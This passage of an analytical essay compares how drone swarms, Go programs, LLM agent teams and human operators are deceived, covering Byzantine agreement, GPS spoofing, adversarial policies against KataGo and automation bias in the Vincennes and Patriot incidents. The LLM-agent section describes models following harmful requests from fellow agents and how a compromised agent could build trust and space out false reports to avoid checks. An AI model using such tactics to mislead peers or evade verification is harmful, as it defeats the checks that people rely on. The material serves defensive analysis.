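The result now stays between 99.3 and 100.7, whatever the fifth drone reports. A slightly false report may remain after trimming, but it does little harm.

The designers have to guess how many drones the enemy might control. If a second drone also reports 600, in place of the honest 102, trimming the highest and lowest reports leaves an average of 267. Trimming can also discard a correct report because it differs from the rest, as when only one drone has a clear view of the launcher and the others have mistaken a lorry for it.

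In a real swarm, each drone may hear from only some of the others. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) uses a version of trimming here. Each robot compares its neighbours' numbers with its own, ignores up to *F* of those above it and up to *F* of those below it, averages the rest and repeats. *F* is the number of compromised robots the group should withstand. The method works if the network has enough links. Roughly, for any two separate groups of robots, enough of the robots in them must hear from at least *F* + 1 robots outside their own group. Otherwise a group may discard everything it hears from outside. An enemy who jams some of the links can therefore weaken the swarm's defence against false reports.

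### Why it takes four drones to cope with one liar

A compromised drone can also send conflicting messages to different drones. Suppose a lead drone and two others must either all attack or all return. The second drone receives "attack" from the leader, but the third reports that the leader sent it "return". The second drone cannot determine whether the leader sent conflicting orders or the third drone falsely reported its order.

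Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved in 1982 that no procedure solves this for three machines. In general, for *n* machines to agree when *f* of them may lie, and nobody can prove what anyone else said, they need

*n* ≥ 3*f* + 1

Settling for approximate agreement, such as attacking within ten minutes of each other, does not lower the number.

Adding a fourth drone solves the problem if only one drone lies. Each of the three followers passes the order it received to the other two, then obeys the majority of the three versions it has. If a follower lies, the other two followers each have two accurate versions, which form a majority. If the leader lies, the followers are all honest, so they have the same three versions and make the same decision.

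The table shows how many drones and messages this requires. The message counts are for Lamport and colleagues' original method. Later methods need far fewer messages but just as many drones.

| Liars to withstand | Drones needed | Messages to settle one order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 7 | 156 |
| 3 | 10 | 3,609 |

This is a heavy burden for a small swarm. A swarm of five or six drones can withstand one member that sends false information. If the enemy shoots down two drones in a swarm of five, the remaining three can't withstand any.

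Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit. The second drone could then show the third an "attack" order with the leader's signature, the third could show its "return" order, and both could detect that the leader had sent conflicting orders. Broadcasting every order to all drones at once, which seems simpler, may still leave them with different orders. Lamport and colleagues warn that even when machines read the same wire, a faulty sender can produce a borderline signal that some read as 0 and others as 1. A weak radio signal could presumably have the same effect.

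The American ballistic missile defence command paid for part of the work behind this result, and one of the examples is a missile defence system with several radars and computing sites. Lamport and colleagues point out that their method makes honest machines use the same value, but that value may still be meaningless if the sensor that supplied it is faulty. Even if every machine in a swarm is honest, they can all agree to attack a decoy, such as an inflatable launcher.

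Another approach is to expel dishonest robots from the swarm. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) tested this mostly in simulation, with swarms that began with 12 robots. The swarms removed dishonest robots but also many honest ones. One reason was a rule against collusion that flagged estimates very close to the swarm's average, because honest estimates also approach that average as the robots come to agree. An enemy who knew such a rule might be able to get honest drones expelled. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) used 12 physical robots, which had to agree on the colour of a landmark even though some of them could be dishonest. The landmark was neither moving nor disguised, so even this test was much easier than finding a launcher.

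### Misled drones that mislead others

An enemy can use a drone against its swarm without capturing it or breaking into its software. In *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026) simulated what happens when one drone receives false navigation signals and passes its wrong position on to the others.

In their main example, five drones fly to a delivery point with an obstacle in the way. The software on each drone combines a pull towards the destination, a push away from obstacles and other drones, and a pull towards neighbours that are too far away. Drone 5 is about to pass the obstacle on the right. The false signal makes drone 4 drift further to the right, which widens the gap between the two drones, so the software pulls drone 5 towards drone 4. This pull and the pull towards the destination outweigh the push away from the obstacle,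 and drone 5 flies into the obstacle. Drone 4, the only one that received a false signal, flies on undamaged, so investigators may look for the fault in the wrong drone.

The false signal shifted drone 4's position by only 5 or 10 metres. Many defences ignore errors of this size because satellite navigation is often that far off, and such errors are usually harmless for a drone flying alone.

Yao and colleagues wrote a program that searches for such weaknesses and ran it on two well-known methods of steering a swarm. The table shows the percentage of simulated missions in which the program found a way to cause a collision.

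| Drones in the swarm | Vicsek method, 5 m error | Vicsek, 10 m | Olfati-Saber method, 5 m | Olfati-Saber, 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28% | 49% | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 42% | 65% | 87% | 99% |
| 15 | 83% | 94% | 97% | 100% |

Larger swarms did worse because they are denser, although adding drones helps a swarm outvote any that send false information. Prioritizing collision avoidance did not solve the problem either. Drones using the Vicsek method, which puts formation first, hit the obstacle. The Olfati-Saber method puts avoidance first, but its drones sometimes stopped in front of the obstacle and others ran into them.

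An enemy in the field would succeed much less often than these figures suggest. The program could try many settings on each mission, while an enemy may get one attempt. Yao and colleagues also assume the attacker knows the swarm's route, the obstacle's position and the steering method, and their simulation had no wind. They mention a drone show in Hong Kong at which 46 drones crashed, but jamming caused those crashes.

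The drones can also check each other's positions. *SwarmRaft* (2025) uses measured distances between drones to work out where those with false positions really are. In simulations with 3 to 17 drones, it reduced the error even when almost half the swarm was reporting false positions. It requires an honest majority, or *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1, where *f* of the *n* drones report false positions. That is fewer than 3*f* + 1, because a bare majority can outvote the false reports as long as every drone receives the same reports. However, one strong transmitter on the ground can spoof every drone in range, leaving no honest majority. This cruder attack may be harder to stop than the careful one in Yao and colleagues' study, which misleads a single drone to avoid detection.

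### An opponent trained to exploit a habit

The best evidence on machines built to beat other machines comes from Go, a board game in which players surround territory and each other's stones. Computers have played it better than any human for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo, with access to the copy's response to any position but not to its internal workings.

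An opponent trained to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97 per cent of its games against it when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength. Training the opponent took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. Amateurs could beat the opponent, but it defeated KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More calculation helped only a little. KataGo still lost 72 per cent of the games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home equipment.

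One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the games. Without help from a computer, he beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time. An enemy might therefore need a computer to find a weapon's weakness, but its soldiers could then exploit that weakness with whatever they had at hand.

Each fix to KataGo stopped the existing attack but not one trained later. Wang and colleagues had first found a simpler trick, which made KataGo end the game too early. When they blocked it with a fixed rule, the program that used the trick lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another opponent, which used the ring. KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with rings. The original ring attack then won none of 50 games against one of the new versions. After more training, it won 47 per cent of games against the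 same version, even though KataGo had more time to calculate.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

- Practice on ring positions stopped the original attack completely. A retrained attacker won up to 92 per cent of games with a slight variation, using 8 per cent of the computation that had gone into the defence.
- Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender produced a version that beat all the earlier attackers. New ones still won 81 to 90 per cent of games when it had limited time to calculate.
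- Replacing the type of neural network inside the program made no difference in kind, since the new version also fell for rings.

People can tell a beginner how to defend against the ring, and the variations make little difference to a human player, but KataGo had to learn each variation almost as if it were new. This strongly supports the view that machines can be skilled without understanding. It is also a problem for Heller's proposal to certify weapons that do at least as well as soldiers, because KataGo would easily pass any such test as long as the examiners played ordinary good moves instead of trying the ring.

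The contest was unequal, though, because nobody can make a fixed copy of a Go master and practise against it for months. If somebody could, they might find human blind spots just as strange. In war, an enemy who captures one drone does have this advantage, because it is a copy of every other drone with the same software. This is the clearest way in which machine deception is new. A spy can study a general for years but can't rehearse against him a million times, and a trick that works on one general may not work on the next.

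War differs from Go in ways that help both attackers and defenders. An attacker can't replay a battle as easily as a board game, and simulations of a captured drone would get some things wrong. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it ought to favour the defender, since the Go program is far better than any human and the attacker has only a limited set of legal moves.

Other games show that ordinary competitions can hide this kind of weakness. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that programs for a card game were closely matched when they played each other but 28 percentage points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them, though only one such opponent was trained per program. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training against varied opponents made programs for a fighting game harder to exploit, but people could still beat them fairly consistently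 by defending and kicking low at the right moment.

### When secret algorithms meet

Machines can also mislead each other when nobody intends it. Noel Sharkey argues that armies will keep their algorithms secret, so nobody can know how two of these algorithms will interact.

A small example shows why secrecy matters. Suppose side A's software sends 0.9 drones for every enemy drone it detects, and side B's software sends 1.2. A's engineers test their rule against a copy of itself, and every confrontation dies down, because 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the numbers shrink with each exchange. Against B, each exchange multiplies the numbers by

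0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08

The number of drones grows from ten to 100 after 30 exchanges, which takes five minutes at ten seconds per exchange. A's rule was cautious, but A could not have predicted the result without knowing B's number. This would be manipulation if a third country started the process with a few decoys; otherwise it is unintended undue influence.

The philosopher David Danks, writing in IEEE Spectrum, compares this risk with stock market "flash crashes", in which trading programs react to each other and prices collapse within minutes. On 6 May 2010, the main American share index lost almost 1,000 points and soon regained most of them. A five-second pause in trading on one important market helped stop the fall. Danks notes that market rules now limit the damage from such interactions.

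Armies would find these rules hard to copy because no one has authority over both sides, as a stock exchange has over everyone who trades on it. Explosions also can't be reversed afterwards, as trades can. Each side could still limit its own machines, for example by requiring a person's approval before more than 20 drones take off in response to an alarm. The limit would do little harm in a false alarm but could do serious harm by delaying the response to a real attack.

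The crash of 2010 also shows how hard it can be to tell an accident from manipulation. American prosecutors later charged a trader in London, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash. Experts still disagree about how much difference he made, even though there was a record of every trade. Investigators would have far less evidence after a battle.

Danks raises the military version as a question and reports no case of it. He also considers the objection that none of this is new because enemies have always fed each other false information. He answers that machines can fail in ways that seem ridiculous to humans, since no ordinary deception would make an intelligence officer mistake a turtle for a rifle. This reply works well for altered images but less well for escalation, because two frightened governments can also drive each other towards war, only more slowly. The danger with machines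 in that case is their higher speed, which leaves nobody time to phone the other side.

### Language models that trust each other

Some of the machines armies want are programs that act through a computer. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) reports on documents that show the American military trying to deploy autonomous AI agents to hack its adversaries. Similar civilian agents, built on language models, already work in teams and message each other in plain language.

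A message from a teammate seems more trustworthy than a note on a table. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues found in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) that models may carry out harmful requests from a fellow agent even if they refuse the same requests from other sources.

Sociologists have a simple model of how opinions spread through a group, and Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, found that it closely matches how language models influence each other. In a simplified form, each agent updates its estimate in every round:

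new estimate = *g* × own evidence + (1 − *g*) × average of the others' estimates

Here *g* is the weight the agent gives its own evidence. Suppose five agents estimate the probability that a building contains a missile launcher. Four have evidence that puts it at 10 per cent. The fifth, which an enemy controls, always reports 100 per cent. The table shows the honest agents' final estimates when there are four of them and when there are 20.

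| Weight on own evidence | 4 honest agents | 20 honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 55% | 25% |
| 50% | 28% | 14% |
| 80% | 15% | 11% |

The compromised agent has only a quarter of the influence on each of the four honest agents, but its claim also reaches them indirectly. When one honest agent raises its estimate in response, the others hear the higher estimate from that agent too. Soon each honest agent hears the false claim from several others and counts it each time, as happens when a rumour spreads through an army. If the agents give no weight to their own evidence, a single agent that never changes its estimate will eventually bring all the others to that estimate, however large the group.

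Abedini and colleagues identify three protections: adding honest agents, which requires more computation; giving more weight to one's own evidence, which makes it harder for the group to agree; and reducing trust in agents that seem hostile. In the example, if each of the four honest agents cuts the compromised agent's weight from a quarter to a twentieth and gives its own evidence a weight of a fifth, the estimates fall from 55 to 25 per cent, the same reduction as adding 16 honest agents. Abedini and colleagues also built a defence that adjusts trust during the discussion, and it worked even against attackers who adapted to it. Such a defence has to distinguish a compromised agent that won't change its position from an agent that is right not to change, as Petrov was.

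### Signatures, permissions and checks

Digital signatures on messages keep an outsider from posing as a member of the swarm, and they remove the need for 3*f* + 1 machines to tolerate *f* faulty ones. But a captured drone may still have its key, which the army can't cancel until it notices the capture. A drone misled by spoofed navigation signals will also put a valid signature on a wrong position.

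Limited permissions reduce the harm a false message can do. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) describes how agents do their tasks better but become more exposed as they trust each other more, and proposes letting trust determine what an agent may do. A weapon could have a simpler, fixed limit, under which a report from another drone could send it to look at a field but could never make it attack, add a type of target or enlarge the area on its map. A false report would then waste flying time, although going to look can also give away a position, as it did at Kotlyne.

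Of these safeguards, only independent checks can reveal that a sincere report is wrong. Before attacking, a drone can look at the target with its own sensors. But if it runs the same recognition model as the drone that sent the report, the same dummy may fool both. A signature can't make up for a missing check. Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and argues that a safeguard in one part of an LLM-based agent system cannot detect an attack on another part.

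An experiment in *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) suggests that autonomous machines should not check all of each other's work. Four agents had to find a password together. An agent could pay a coin to check a teammate's work. An agent that proposed a wrong password died, and if nobody proposed one, an agent died at random. With a teammate that was always right, four of the six models tested cut their checks by about 60 to 85 per cent. The model that kept checking at almost the same rate did worst in every scenario with setbacks, and 99 per cent of its deaths came from indecision.

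An enemy could exploit the trust that models place in a reliable teammate. A compromised drone that sent accurate reports for a month would probably face few checks when it sent a false one. Chen also found, most clearly in two Claude models, that two mistakes in a row caused much longer-lasting suspicion than two mistakes far apart, so a patient enemy would space out its false reports. The experiment tested unreliable teammates rather than hostile ones, and it was small, with five to ten runs in most conditions.

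A swarm can avoid part of this problem by deciding what to check based on the stakes rather than on the reporting drone's record. A drone could accept another's report of a clear flight path without checking it, but every attack would require a check with a different kind of sensor, even if the reporting drone had been right a hundred times.

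## How the record of human operators compares

A compromised drone could send accurate reports for a month to build trust before sending its first false one. This method worked on people long before drones existed. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo, posed as a German spy in London while secretly working for Britain. In the early hours of 6 June 1944, he radioed the Germans a true warning that the Allied invasion fleet had sailed, timed to arrive too late to be of use. Three days later he told them that the Normandy landing was a diversion and that the main attack would come at the Pas-de-Calais. The Germans kept strong forces around Calais for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross.

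Pujol's messages were part of a much larger deception. The Allies invented an army group in south-east England, gave it a real and famous commander, General George Patton, and transmitted the radio traffic such a force would produce. They also knew from intercepted messages that Hitler and almost all of his senior advisers already expected a landing at the Pas-de-Calais, so they only had to keep the Germans from changing their minds. This is an example of Magruder's principle, which holds that strengthening an existing belief is easier than creating a new one. It is named after John Magruder, a Confederate general who in 1862 marched his small force around in view of an opponent who already overestimated it.

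Deception works better when it fits what the target already believes, and an Allied failure in 1943 shows this more clearly than the success in 1944. In Operation Cockade, the Allies threatened invasions of France and Norway, partly to draw out the German air force with a feint at Boulogne. The Germans did not respond to the feint, because an Allied invasion of France that year was obviously unlikely. The Allies were better prepared in 1944, but they also had a story the Germans already believed.

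*Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* (Heuer, 1981) uses experimental psychology to explain the principle. Existing beliefs have the most influence when new information is vague and arrives in small pieces, as intelligence usually does. No single report is enough to change an analyst's mind, and analysts rarely have time to review all the reports together. In Heuer's most extreme example, the British tried to discredit a German agent they had turned, so that their other turned agents would look more loyal to Germany. The Germans kept trusting him however blatantly he behaved.

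### How often deception works on people

The American researcher Barton Whaley collected cases of deception and surprise in war from 1914 to 1968 and concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, however experienced their victims. If that were true, machines could hardly do worse than human operators. But the historical record may overstate the success rate, because successful deceptions become famous and failed ones, such as a dummy army that nobody noticed, may go unrecorded. Suppose armies attempt 100 deceptions and half of them work. If historians hear about 45 of the successes and five of the failures, their records will show a 90 per cent success rate. Heuer makes a similar point about analysts, who may overestimate how common deception is because successful cases are easy to remember.

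Experiments on lying avoid this problem because the researchers know about every lie. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of studies in which more than 24,000 people had judged whether someone was lying. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies. Police officers and other professionals did no better than students.

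The people in these experiments usually watched strangers briefly and had nothing to check their stories against. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had uncovered lies in their own lives, most said they had heard from somebody else or found physical evidence, often long afterwards. The 54 per cent figure is therefore a reasonable guide for a soldier questioning a stranger at a checkpoint, but it is probably too low for an analyst who can check files and make calls. The figure also gives little support to the idea that people can sense deception from experience alone. Petrov's doubts, too, came mostly from what he knew about missiles and his computer.

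### What the crew of the USS *Vincennes* believed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The ship carried Aegis, then the world's most sophisticated air-defence system. Aegis recorded its data, so investigators could compare what the system had shown with what the crew said they had seen.

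Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian speedboats under the plane's route. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and the captain, Will Rogers, ordered a turn so sharp that loose objects flew around the control room.

Soon after take-off, an operator's identification device picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s used. The signal probably came from a fighter on the ground. The operator had set the device to listen around the airport, and it did not follow the airliner automatically. He announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screens. *The Fog of War*, a US Navy history (Cox, 2018), recounts that a sailor then looked for the flight in the timetable and missed it, partly because the room was dark and Dubai was in a different time zone. One officer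 jumped up and said it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

The table compares the ship's recordings with what crew members reported or remembered. The figures, converted to metric units, come from the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

| | Recorded by the ship | Reported or remembered by crew members |
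|---|---|---|
| Identification code | Civilian only | Military, as used by F-14s |
| Height 28 km from the ship | 3,350 m | 2,350 m |
| Height at missile launch | 3,950 m | 2,400 m |
| Direction | Climbing | Descending |
| Speed at launch | 710 km/h | 820 km/h |

The aircraft's height appeared only on small readouts at the consoles, not on the large screens. The officer who advised Rogers on air defence had a readout directly in front of him but relied on what his colleagues were calling out. He told the investigators that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

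Two navy medical specialists suggested that the crew, under stress, had seen the attack they expected. Arkin later cited this "scenario fulfillment" in his case for robots. Cox adds the simpler explanation that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one, 4474, to an American jet descending towards an aircraft carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received an accurate answer about the jet instead of the airliner.

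The recordings partly support Cox. About two minutes before the launch, somebody on the ship selected track 4474 for five seconds. That aircraft was 200 kilometres away and flying at 830 km/h, close to the speed the crew reported and much faster than the airliner. The mix-up may account for part of the error, but it can't explain why nobody used the readouts to correct it.

David Carlson, captain of the USS *Sides*, a smaller American ship nearby, correctly concluded that the aircraft was an airliner. He had also heard that it was an F-14, but when he had his missile radar lock on to it, which should have alarmed a fighter pilot, it did not react. It was also climbing and gave off no fighter's radar signals. Carlson did not pass on his conclusion because he assumed that the *Vincennes*, with its better radar, had better information than he did.

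The Department of Defense found that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false altitude report mattered. General George Crist thought it may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe thought it probably was not, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings.

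Before the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, its Aegis system showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code. A person still had to conclude from this that it was an airliner. Admiral William Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the identification.

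Nobody was trying to deceive the crew of the *Vincennes*, but what they knew made them more willing to believe in an attack, much as an enemy's deception might have. They had heard warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend, they knew that Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before. An autonomous weapon might not have spared the airliner either. Most of the signs that worried Crowe were real, so a weapon programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that approached and ignored warnings would also have fired.

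### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and the navigator. The battery's system had wrongly identified the aircraft as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. Such missiles home in on radars, so the battery's crew believed they were the target, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

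The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for recognising these missiles covered models from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's transponder, a second safeguard, failed to answer the battery's coded signal. FlightGlobal reports that it had probably lost power, though it appeared to the crew to be working normally. The battery was also operating in what the inquiry called autonomous mode, which here means that it was working without its usual link to headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

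US Central Command blamed the transponder and said the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 55403* lists eight contributory factors from the inquiry, of which five concern how the Army had set up and used Patriot and only one concerns the transponder. The Register (2004) carried a harsher account that described the soldiers as inexperienced, heavily reliant on technology, and short of equipment that could have helped them.

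Two more incidents followed within two weeks. In one, a Patriot radar tracked an American fighter by mistake, and the fighter bombed the radar. In the other, on 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his aircraft carrier. Scharre writes in *Army of None* that a false missile track had appeared on the battery's screens. An officer ordered the launchers to get ready, not to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready. If this account is right, nobody decided to shoot, even though there were people in the loop.

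According to SpaceNews, a 2005 summary of an investigation by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that Patriot had too much autonomy, was poor at telling friend from foe, and could not combine its radar data with data from other battlefield sensors. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board as calling the identification problem "not exactly a surprise". Tests had exposed such problems since the early 1990s. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) recommended operating the systems manually.

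Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports that Patriot also apparently shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the invasion, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With so many friendly flights, Patriot was likely to misclassify one eventually, even if such errors were very rare, which is the same problem as with the false alarms in Petrov's case.

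Blaming the Patriot crews for trusting the machine too much may be unfair. Kahn and colleagues distinguish between an operator who relies too much on a machine and an army whose procedures tell him to. According to Central Command, the crew that shot down the Tornado did what the rules required. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two fatal incidents as a cascade of human and machine failures, aided by a habit of leaving the system on its automatic settings. These cases can't provide an error rate, because a crew that rightly overruled the computer caused no accident and therefore no inquiry.

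### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. They may miss something because the machine gave no alert, or do something wrong by following its instructions. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid noticed 97 per cent of the events that mattered. Students with an aid that was usually right noticed only 59 per cent of the events that the aid missed, although their instruments were just as good.

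Training does not make people immune to such errors. In a related simulator study, professional pilots received a false message reporting an engine fire and shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed it was healthy. Some later remembered further signs of fire that had not been there, much as the *Vincennes* crew remembered a descent.

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger experiment with a military theme. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. Participants completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds, they then received advice from either an artificial intelligence or a human analyst and could change their answer.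 The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after advice from the AI. Their predicted chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for those with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. But changing an answer is not necessarily automation bias, because the advice was right about half the time. Participants had also scored only 53 per cent in the practice rounds, on a question with two possible answers, so they were nearly guessing and could reasonably listen to an adviser.

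In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to wrong advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of cases and the civilians in 18.2 per cent. These estimates are adjusted for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI.

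This is the best evidence so far that military education protects people from a machine's mistakes, but it has several weaknesses. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey. The cadets were also better at the task itself, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. Participants were not under fire, and they made their own judgement before seeing the machine's, which an operator watching video with labels already drawn on it cannot do.

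The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while for the civilians this made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. They are probably right about ordinary use, since a tested system deserves more trust than an untested one, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. An enemy who found a way to fool a certified system would benefit if operators trusted its advice because it was certified.

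Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45 per cent of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because it is a share of all the easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice was correct in only about half of those. Taken literally, it would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count probably includes many people who already had the right answer and so had nothing to change.

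These experiments measured how people respond when a machine happens to be wrong, and none involved an enemy. An enemy who has fooled the machine can also arrange what the person sees. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, whose 2016 review Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. So the more reliable a weapon is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice the rare occasion when someone has deceived it.

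### What a supervisor adds

How much protection a supervisor gives depends on what he does in the cases where the machine is wrong:

share of deceptions that get through = P(machine fooled) × P(supervisor agrees, if machine fooled)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that deceptions fool a machine 20 per cent of the time and would fool a supervisor working alone 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 per cent of deceptions get past both. But if the supervisor accepts the machine's mistaken judgement 80 per cent of the time, 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 per cent get past both, compared with 20 per cent with no supervisor. The supervisor's skill when working alone hasn't changed, but he now catches one in five of the machine's mistakes instead of seven in ten.

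Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks the distinction between an autonomous weapon and a system that only advises a person is superficial in practice, because automation bias is likely to affect the person. That is nearly true in the second calculation, but the cadets' results suggest it is too pessimistic for trained people who can look for themselves. Devitt (2022) is more concerned that armies create conditions in which layers of processed information "nudge or coerce" operators into complying with the algorithm. Operators who have to explain every refusal but none of their approvals will agree more often, regardless of training.

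A supervisor who is good at exactly what the machine is bad at, such as telling a patterned turtle from a rifle, could do better than one whose errors are merely independent of the machine's, and let through fewer than 6 per cent.

The experimental rates for cadets and civilians can't go into the formula unadjusted, because they count only people who switched to the machine's wrong answer. People who had already given that answer on their own would also fail to stop a deception, but the rates leave them out.

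### A hundred people and a hundred copies

An average error rate can hide the most important difference between soldiers and machines, which is that identical machines in the same situation make the same mistake together. Suppose a new trick has a 30 per cent chance of fooling each of 100 soldiers, independently of the others, and a 10 per cent chance of fooling a certain machine. If the army has 100 identical copies of that machine in the same situation, the trick fools either all of them or none.

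| | 100 independent people | 100 identical machines |
|---|---|---|
| Average number fooled | 30 | 10 |
| Typical result | 21 to 39 fooled | None fooled |
| Chance that at least half are fooled | About 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Worst case with a realistic chance | About 45 fooled | All 100 fooled |

This is correlated failure, in which many units fail at once because they share the same weakness. The machines do better on average but much worse in the worst case. Which matters more depends on the job. If each fooled unit wastes one missile, the army should prefer the machines, which will waste a third as many in the long run. If the units are guarding a city and the defence collapses when half of them fail, the army should prefer the people.

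An enemy can also save a trick that has worked on one captured copy of a machine for his main attack. But once the army discovers the trick, it can send the same correction to every machine overnight. Teaching 100 people takes longer, and some of them will forget.

Real people are not independent. They have the same training, read the same intelligence and listen to each other. If *p* is the chance of fooling one person, *n* the number of people and *r* the correlation between any two of them, the typical spread around the average is

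√(*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*))

The spread is about 5 people with no correlation but about 15 with a correlation of only 0.1, so it is no longer extraordinary for half of them to fall for the trick on a bad day. On the *Vincennes*, three other crew members supported the report that the airliner was descending, and the investigators could not tell whether they had reached that belief independently. Almost all of the German high command was wrong about Calais in 1944.

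Machines need not be identical either, if the army buys its models from different suppliers. The example compares two extremes, and most real forces will fall somewhere in between.

### Tests with the same deceptive input

A fair comparison would show people and machines the same fakes, as researchers have done with altered pictures. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues made small changes to photographs that fooled several image-recognition models, then showed the photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more mistakes on these photographs than on ones where the same changes had been flipped upside down before being added. In 2023 a team led by Vijay Veerabadran showed people two altered versions of a picture, with no time limit, and asked them, for example, which looked more like a cat. People were slightly more likely than chance to choose the version that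 a model took for a cat, even when the changes were nearly invisible.

The tricks that fool image classifiers can therefore also affect people, but far more weakly. With unlimited time, people showed a slight preference in answering two odd questions, but they did not believe that a vase was a cat. This is good evidence that machines are easier to mislead with this kind of fake. It also supports Heller's point that conditions matter, because people who had only a glance did worse.

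The result is different for spoken lies. David Markowitz and Timothy Levine reported in 2025 that AI models judging recordings of people under questioning recognised about 86 per cent of the lies but only about 20 per cent of the true statements. Their average accuracy was 53 per cent, almost the same as the human score in Bond and DePaulo's analysis, but the models in this test suspected nearly everybody, whereas people believed too much. A machine like that at a checkpoint would be hard to talk past and dangerous for honest travellers. The models became more trusting in a less interrogative setting, so the result may not hold for a different kind of questioning.

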